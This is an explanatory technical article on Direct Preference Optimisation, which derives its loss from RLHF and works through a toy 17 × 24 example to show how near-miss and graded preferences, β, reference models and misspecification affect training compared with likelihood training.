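# Direct Preference Optimisation as an alternative to likelihood training, and its use with near-miss and graded preferences

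## Background: likelihood training, preference pairs and near misses

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a simpler way to achieve what reinforcement learning from human feedback already did. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert traces its use from Zephyr-β in October 2023 to Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training.

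Likelihood training, the older method, trains the model to imitate good responses only. DPO also trains it on wrong responses, and whoever assembles the data can choose which ones. These may be ordinary failures or near misses, which are almost-right outputs picked because the model is prone to them.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and π for the model:

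π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_(T−1)) × π(end|x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Every response that begins with 408 also begins with 40, so without this factor, 40 would always be at least as probable as 408.

Suppose the prompt is "17 × 24 = ?" and a toy model gives complete responses the following probabilities.

| Response | How it arises | Probability | Log-probability |
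|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | Correct | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 398 | A slip in carrying | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| 41 | Addition instead of multiplication | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Everything else | Many different answers | 0.20 | – |

If the toy model writes one digit per token, its probability of 0.40 for 408 might be the product of 0.50 for the 4, 0.85 for the 0 after it, 0.95 for the 8 and 0.99 for stopping. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, notes that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 puts up to three digits in one token. For Llama 3, the choice between 408 and 398 would be a single step.

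Products like this shrink fast. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, too small for the number formats models usually run in. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, here about −347, which a computer can handle easily. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, and DPO works with differences of this kind. For example, 408 is 0.40/0.35 ≈ 1.14 times as probable as 398, so their log-probabilities differ by 0.13.

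### Likelihood training

Likelihood training adjusts a model to raise the log-probability of given target responses. Practitioners also call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or imitation. For one prompt and one target response the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

−log π(y|x)

The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With 408 as the target, the toy model's loss is 0.92; raising the probability of 408 to 0.90 would reduce it to 0.11. In practice, developers average the loss over many examples. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, they usually count only the response tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

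This formula does not include the probability of 398, so the loss is 0.92 whether the remaining 0.60 of probability is mostly on 398, mostly on 41, or spread over a thousand strange answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, similarly object that the likelihood objective does not distinguish major errors from minor ones. Their example is summarisation, where inventing a fact is much worse than missing the apt synonym. Raising the probability of 408 must lower the probability of other answers, but experiments are needed to find how much of the reduction falls on 398.

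A second difficulty is that imitation offers no way to mark mistakes in the training text as something to know about and avoid. Rafailov and colleagues give two examples. A coding assistant should recognise common programming errors so that it can correct them, but it should not make them as often as programmers do. Similarly, if half the population believes a misconception, a model should not assert it in half its answers.

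### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair supplies such a mark. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Much of its appeal is practical because, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. In some domains the label can be assigned automatically. For a maths problem, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", a developer can sample one response with the instruction and one without it, then use a few lines of code to confirm which complies.

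Learning from comparisons requires some rule that connects them to a score. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response a number r(x, y), its reward, and sets the chance that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y_w)) gives the form in which the model normally appears:

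P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.50. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73. It rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference of 4. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

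Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, and it has several limitations. Human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. On an arithmetic question whose answer is 408, any competent judge will always prefer 408 to 398, but σ reaches 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. The model also gives only the probability that one response wins, which, as Amini and colleagues stress, differs from how much better that response is.

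### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley–Terry model in stages. Developers first fine-tune a model by likelihood training, then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to mark the better one. They use these labels to train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model π to maximise the average of r(x, y) over its sampled responses, minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language model among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing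 onto one high-scoring answer. The procedure is laborious because the reward model is often as large as the language model and the training algorithm is sensitive to its settings. DPO optimises the same objective through a loss on the preference pairs themselves.

KL here stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π

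To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the trained model, computes the log-probability of each under both models and averages the differences. Suppose the toy model is the reference and training has moved all the probability onto 408. Every sample is then 408, and the divergence is log 1 − log 0.40 = 0.92.

The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the reference model first, the average runs over the reference model's responses. The response 398 makes up 35% of these, and the trained model now gives it zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* that likelihood training is equivalent to minimising a divergence with the training data first. It therefore penalises a model severely for leaving out anything in the data, including mistakes.

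Some 2026 reinforcement-learning recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Standard DPO still needs a reference model because the reference probabilities are part of its loss.

### Near misses

A single carrying error can produce 398 as the answer to 17 × 24. By hand, 17 × 24 is 17 × 4 plus 17 × 20, or 68 + 340 = 408. Calculating the 68 starts with 7 × 4 = 28, which means writing 8 and carrying 2. Carrying 1 instead gives 58, and 58 + 340 is 398.

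Language models do fail in roughly this way when they have to answer without a calculator. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, including every pair of two-digit numbers, and allowed only a few tokens for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average (398 is off by 2.5%). Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication was almost always off by one in a single digit when it erred, as a carry one unit too high or too low would produce. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) sorts models' mistakes on four-digit multiplication into a few types: a carry added or omitted, one digit wrong, or one digit wrong by no more than two.

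The toy example simplifies which wrong answers a model is likely to give. When Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, so its typical error on 17 × 24 = 408 would look more like 428 than 398. The Llama and Gemma models in the same study did not show this pattern, so the likely wrong answers depend on the model.

A near miss is an incorrect output that is close to a correct one in form, meaning or reasoning. In arithmetic, 398 is a near miss for 408. In translation, "He ate nothing" is a near miss for the French sentence "Il n'a presque rien mangé", which means "He ate almost nothing". In code, `sum(range(1, n))` is a near miss for a Python function that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It leaves out n because Python's `range` stops short of its end value, so the correct expression is `sum(range(1, n + 1))`. *Enhancing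 Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) contains many similar errors, in which a wrong tool call (a request that a model sends to an outside program) differs from the right one by only a few tokens.

An answer can be close to the correct one in form but far from it in meaning. "He ate almost everything" differs from the correct translation by one word but means the opposite. An error can also have an obvious cause without being a near miss, since 41 is as easy to explain as 398. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits, and found both near misses and errors that had obvious causes but were not near misses. Misplaced carries and misaligned columns together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carry errors mostly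 left only a few digits wrong, while a misalignment could make nearly all of them wrong.

The literature uses the term "near miss" loosely. *Learning What to Learn* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, counts a wrong response as a near miss if it contains a meaningful attempt and a concrete final answer, so 41 with a few lines of working might qualify. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) uses the term for fluent, coherent answers that break a requirement of the prompt, such as an answer in three bullet points when the prompt ruled them out. A hard negative is a rejected response picked or built because it is difficult to tell from the chosen one. The selection rule in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) favours wrong solutions that the model is confident in and that are close to a correct one. By that rule, 398 is a good candidate and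 41, at 0.05, is a poor one.

### Graded preferences

A preference pair records which of two responses is better. A graded preference also records by how much, or places responses on more than two levels. For the multiplication, the levels might be correct (408), near miss (398) and wrong (41). For the translation, a rater might give "He ate almost nothing" five points, "He ate nothing" three and "He ate almost everything" one. For code, the grade might be the share of tests a program passes. A function that averages a list correctly but crashes on an empty one could pass nine tests in ten.

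The choice of measure can matter more than the decision to grade. The faulty `sum(range(1, n))` is a few characters from correct but gives the wrong result for every positive integer n. Grading by tests would therefore rank it level with a program that does not run, while grading by text similarity would rank it near the top.

Graded labels are fairly common. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale for comparing two responses, and the annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the labels to chosen and rejected before training, which discards the degree of preference.

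Likelihood training on 408 makes no use of the fact that 398 is wrong, or of the way in which it is wrong. A preference pair with 408 chosen and 398 rejected marks 398 as worse, and a grade can add that 398 is a lesser error than 41. The loss, rather than the pair or the grade, determines where the 0.35 probability should go once training takes it away from 398.

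## How DPO turns a comparison into a training loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF has an exact theoretical solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward that any language model implies relative to a reference model. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. The short derivation shows how far the loss controls the probabilities of 408, 398 and everything else.

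### The best model for a given reward

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses y sampled from π, minus β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence is also an average over responses sampled from π, so both terms fit inside one average:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation with the same answer. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the quantity to minimise is

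average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator does not generally sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

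Suppose that 408 has a reward of 1, every other answer to 17 × 24 has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Multiplying the reference probability of 408 by e gives 0.40 × 2.72 = 1.09. The other answers still total 0.60, so Z is 1.69. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.64 for 408, 0.21 for 398 and 0.03 for 41. A smaller β raises the probability of 408 further, to 0.83 at β = 0.5 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. For every β, 398 stays seven times as probable as 41 because both have a reward of 0.

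The formula is of little direct use for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach π\* without calculating it.

### From the reward to the loss

DPO avoids the sum by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

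r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 1, log Z is 0.523. For 408, the first term is log(0.644/0.40) = 0.477, and adding log Z gives 1. For 398, the first term is log(0.207/0.35) = −0.523, and adding log Z gives 0, as it should.

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the rearranged formula into it therefore cancels β log Z(x):

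P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The right-hand side now requires only the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, which take four forward passes and no sampling to compute.

So far the reward has been the starting point and π\* the result. In practice a developer has the comparisons but not the reward, so DPO puts the trainable model π in the place of π\* and adjusts it until the comparisons in the dataset are as probable as possible. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss for one pair is

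−log σ(margin) = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Developers average this over the pairs in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses.

DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, although it is often contrasted with maximum likelihood. It differs from supervised fine-tuning in the data whose likelihood it maximises. Supervised fine-tuning treats the response 408 as the observation and raises the probability that the model writes it. In DPO the observation is the verdict "408 beats 398", and training raises the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to that verdict, given the implicit rewards. RLHF uses the same loss to train a reward model, but DPO uses a language model in place of the reward model. Lambert thinks this is widely misunderstood, because people tend to think of DPO as training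 a policy (the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts) and forget that it is fitting a reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can use rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref) without loss of generality, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. For any reward function, exactly one π has implicit rewards that match it up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and such an amount does not change the best model.

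### The loss on the multiplication example

At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. The margin is therefore zero for every pair, which makes σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss log 2 ≈ 0.693.

Take the pair with 408 chosen and 398 rejected, and set β to 0.1. Suppose training raises 408 from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowers 398 from 0.35 to 0.10. Then

implicit reward of 408 = 0.1 × log(0.60/0.40) = 0.041

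implicit reward of 398 = 0.1 × log(0.10/0.35) = −0.125

margin = 0.041 + 0.125 = 0.166

loss = −log σ(0.166) = 0.614

The model began near a tie between the two answers and now writes the correct one six times as often as the wrong one. Yet the loss has fallen by only about a ninth, and the implied chance that 408 wins the comparison is 0.54. At this β, a small reduction in the loss can accompany a large change in what the model writes.

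The margin depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio, so the loss would also be 0.614 if the probability of 408 had fallen to 0.30 and that of 398 to 0.05. This causes real trouble when the two responses are similar. The loss also has no term for 41 or the many other wrong answers, so training can affect them only through the network parameters that all responses share.

### The gradient

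Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and disappear on differentiation. For one pair, this leaves

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters of π. The term ∇ log π(y_w|x) pushes up the chosen response, and it is exactly the step that likelihood training would take on that response. The term −∇ log π(y_l|x) pushes down the rejected response, and is likelihood training in reverse. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair by how badly the implicit rewards order it. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.88 if the margin is −2 and 0.02 if the margin is 4, so DPO spends most of its effort on pairs that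 it still gets wrong and gradually leaves the others alone.

Without the weight, training would keep lowering the rejected response's probability indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Lowering the probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 1 to 10⁻³. Rafailov and colleagues tested this unweighted version, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), under the name "unlikelihood". Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the trained model wrote almost nothing but the word "when", repeated to the end of the output. They attribute this to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and they excluded the method from their main summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was meaningless.

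Removing the weight probably does so much damage because the reference model appears in the gradient only inside it. Without the weight, the gradient no longer depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, and β becomes a constant multiplier on the step size.

SLiC-HF, a method that slightly predates DPO, uses a hard cutoff instead of a sigmoid to stop the push. Its comparison term pushes two responses apart at full strength until their log-probabilities differ by a set amount, and then not at all (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). SLiC-HF has no reference model, and a likelihood term on a good response keeps the model from drifting.

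### β and the reference model

In the DPO loss, the penalty strength β determines how far the log-probabilities must move to match a given preference, so a smaller β allows the same data to change the model much more. If judges prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the best-fitting margin is 1. With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to grow by a factor of e², or about 7. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

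For a fixed change in the probabilities, a larger β gives a larger margin, so the effect looks reversed. The table shows this for three values of β, using the earlier change in which the probability of 408 rose to 0.60 and that of 398 fell to 0.10.

| β | Margin | Implied chance that 408 wins | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.54 | 0.614 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.70 | 0.362 | 0.30 |
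| 1 | 1.658 | 0.84 | 0.174 | 0.16 |

The pair has lost most of its weight at β = 1 but very little at β = 0.1. At β = 1, training will therefore soon depend mainly on other pairs.

When judges sometimes disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, so the dataset and β fix the model's final distance from the reference model in advance. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes the distance as static in this sense, but the description fails for arithmetic, where 408 beats 398 in every comparison and the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, at any β. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a variant covered in the same lecture, avoids this by replacing the sigmoid with a squared error, which trains the log of the ratio to grow by 1/(2β) and penalises both overshooting and undershooting. With β = 0.1 the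 target is 5, so 408 should become about 148 times more probable relative to 398 than it was in the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lambert recalls that other groups took some months to get DPO working, partly because it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

The reference model also provides the baseline for each response, so the margin measures change from that baseline. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.01 for 408 and 0.90 for 398. If training raises the ratio of 408's probability to 398's by the same factor as before, 5.25, the margin is again 0.166 and the loss is again 0.614, but 398 is still 17 times as probable as 408. A positive margin therefore does not guarantee that the model prefers the right answer, and a developer has to look at the probabilities or sample responses to find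 out.

In the derivation, the natural reference is the model that produced the dataset's responses, which has usually had supervised fine-tuning. Developers who use a dataset from elsewhere may not have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first run likelihood training on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data. OpenAI's guide to DPO similarly recommends supervised fine-tuning on some or all of the preferred responses before DPO. In practice, then, DPO usually follows likelihood training rather than replacing it.

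Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and store them, instead of keeping a second model in memory. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by about half.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

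The most controlled test used film reviews. The researchers gave GPT-2-large the first few words of a review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six possible pairs. The classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each optimises it.

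The summarisation experiment started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that others had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the new summaries against the human ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always writes its most probable token. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, but DPO did not. Likelihood training on only the better summary in each pair brought no significant improvement over the starting model, whereas DPO, which also uses the worse summary, improved on it a good deal.

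In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when prompted to look for a concise summary, but only 47% when prompted simply to choose the better one. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the human-written ones, and PPO's won 26%.

The dialogue test used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Pythia. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the chosen responses in the dataset. It performed about as well as sampling 128 responses and letting a reward model pick the best, which is far too slow for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO is weak because the researchers could not get a public PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

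These results showed that a simple loss could match a complicated procedure on small models with hardly any tuning. The claim that DPO outperforms reinforcement learning has less support. Lambert cites several later studies, some with controlled data, in which reinforcement learning did slightly better.

### When the model cannot represent every policy

The derivation assumes that π can be any probability distribution. Otherwise training might be unable to reach π\*, and the formula linking π\* to the reward would not describe any model that training could produce. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, and changing one response's probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out the consequences. In statistics, a misspecified model is one that cannot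 match the process that generated the data, however much data there is.

They show that DPO then converges to the closest approximation to the true reward that the network can represent. Which approximation is closest depends on the dataset, because pairs that appear more often count for more. RLHF with an accurate reward model doesn't depend on the dataset in this way, because it scores responses generated by the model being trained. The two methods can therefore produce different models, and in a small counterexample in the paper they change the model in opposite directions.

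There is no prompt and there are only three responses, with true rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The model has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^(−θ) for best, e^θ for middle, 1 for worst

At θ = 0, the model is the reference model and gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ favours the middle response over the worst but also lowers the probability of the best. The implicit reward difference is βθ for middle minus worst and −βθ for best minus worst. The true differences are 1 and 2, so no value of θ can match both.

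Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between middle and worst. DPO fits those by setting βθ close to 1, so with β = 1, θ is also close to 1. The table compares this with the θ of about −1 that maximises the RLHF objective for the same model, rewards and β.

| Response | True reward | Reference | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
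| Worst | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average true reward | – | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely of the three and left the model worse than it was before training. This happened even though the labels follow the true rewards, the supply of data is unlimited and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss. If only the mix of pairs had been different, with most comparisons between the best and middle responses, DPO would have set θ to −0.5 and raised the average reward to 2.20. Training on a dataset that mostly compares near misses with worse errors and seldom includes the correct answer could cause the same harm.

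A single parameter ties responses together much more tightly than the billions in a language model do, so the example proves that the failure is possible without indicating how common it is. Some evidence on that comes from AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose. It gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ and adds the difference to the margin:

margin = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)

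The δ values account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot express. Without constraints, they could fit every label by themselves, and the network would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to adjustments that would not change the RLHF solution, at least for small movements away from the reference model. This requires the average of δ(y) × ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses to be zero. In practice, a penalty term in the loss keeps that average small.

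In the three-response example, the restriction means δ must be equal for the best and middle responses. Measured from the worst response, the true rewards are 2 for best and 1 for middle. Setting both δ values to 1.5 leaves 0.5 for best and −0.5 for middle, which the model can express exactly with βθ = −0.5. So the best response becomes more probable, provided the dataset contains at least a few comparisons of each kind. With β = 1, the model moves only about half as far as it would under RLHF. The two solutions converge as β grows, and the paper's proofs cover the case of large β.

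Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, they both trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one for training. Llama answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. The gap between the two methods was wider when they trained Llama on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro. It then scored 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO, compared with 31.7% and 32.6% after two other DPO variants, one of them IPO.

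A further experiment, which froze part of the network, gives stronger evidence that misspecification was the problem. Better scores alone would not show this, because the extra variables might help for other reasons. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only the last layer or a small add-on to it was trained. The theory predicts this, since a network with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. A drawback is that AuxDPO needs the reference model's gradient for each response, and for large models it can enforce the restriction on the extra variables only approximately, one batch at a time.

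### DPO in 2026

DPO remains common in open models, usually as one of several training stages. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers applied it to reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines it with a second preference loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2 uses a version that corrects for length, followed by reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

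Cloud companies sell DPO to customers who want to adapt a model without writing their own training code. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists it alongside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, and Microsoft (2026) published a guide to running it in its Foundry service. OpenAI's service took a prompt with one preferred and one non-preferred reply and let customers set β from 0 to 2, but the company is leaving this market. According to its timeline, it closed all self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

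## What likelihood training does to wrong outputs

The DPO loss explicitly lowers the probability of the wrong answer, 398. Likelihood training on the correct answer, 408, could also lower it as a side effect, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. If this side effect were dependable, rejected responses would add little to training. It works well when there are only a few possible outputs, but in language models it is often weak, and the probability of a wrong output can even rise.

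### When every response has its own probability

Imagine a model that stores a separate score, called a logit, for every response to 17 × 24. To turn the scores z into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

π(y) = exp(z_y) / sum over all responses y′ of exp(z_y′)

The derivative of log π(408) with respect to the logit of 408 is 1 − π(408), and with respect to the logit of any other response y it is −π(y). Likelihood training on 408 therefore raises the logit of 408 and lowers every other logit in proportion to that response's probability. The table shows one step with a step size of 1.

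| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 398 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| 41 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | Close to 0 for each answer | 0.16 |

The near miss, 398, loses 42% of its probability, while 41 loses only 22%. Nobody has labelled 398 as wrong, but training lowers its probability the most because the model was so likely to write it.

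In DPO, the −π(y) terms cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other, so a step raises the logit of 408, lowers that of 398 by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged. The two methods differ most once 398 has become rare. When its probability is 0.01, likelihood training lowers its logit with a gradient of only 0.01, while DPO still lowers it as strongly as it raises the logit of 408.

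In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that training a classifier towards the right class is almost the same as training it away from the wrong ones, because there are so few. A language model has so many possible outputs that raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others.

A comparison with only two possible outputs fits this argument. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the incorrect label the rejected one. They had 283,011 training examples and measured accuracy on a separate development set.

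| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Likelihood training for 3 epochs, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Likelihood training for 9 epochs, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang ran each setting once, so differences of this size may be noise. With two labels, the losses are also nearly the same. Their DPO loss has no reference model and would equal the likelihood loss at β = 1 (they used 0.2). Training all the parameters instead of a small add-on made a difference of 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, more than the choice of loss did.

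### When responses share parameters

A language model has no separate logit for 398 as a whole. The same parameters produce every response, and a training step that raises 408 changes them all. For a small step of size η, the effect on a rejected response is approximately

change in log π(y_l|x) = η × ∇ log π(y_w|x) · ∇ log π(y_l|x)

The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. In the imaginary model, the product for 408 and 398 is −0.47, so training on 408 makes 398 less likely. In a neural network the product can be positive, and then training on the correct response makes the wrong one more likely too. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into three factors: how similarly the network treats the two examples, how far its prediction is from the training target, and the normalisation that makes probabilities sum to 1. Only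 the normalisation guarantees any competition between responses.

Training on a correct answer also directly lowers the probability of only a few tokens in a wrong one. If the correct answer is 408 and the wrong one is 398, raising the probability of 4 as the first digit lowers the probability of 3. But the 9 and the 8 in 398 come after a 3, and that context never occurs in training on 408. Training therefore doesn't directly lower the probability of those two digits, and anything the model learns about writing three-digit answers may raise it. The same is true of nearly all the tokens in a rejected response of several hundred tokens.

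Learning the format of an answer can therefore make both right and wrong answers more probable. Suppose a model without fine-tuning answers "17 × 24 = ?" with a bare number only 10% of the time, and otherwise continues with more exercises, as a worksheet would. If 40% of the bare numbers are 408 and 35% are 398, their probabilities are 0.040 and 0.035. The developer then trains the model on correct answers to thousands of other problems. It learns to give a bare number every time and gets slightly better at arithmetic, so the probability of 408 rises to 0.50 and that of 398 to 0.30. The model now writes the near miss, 398, over eight times as often, even though its share of the bare numbers has fallen from 35% to 30%.

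In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed a rise of this kind in a pilot study. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. The two responses in a pair are usually the same general kind of reply, so the rise probably reflects the model learning to write dialogue. The pilot does not show that fine-tuning made bad replies more common relative to good ones.

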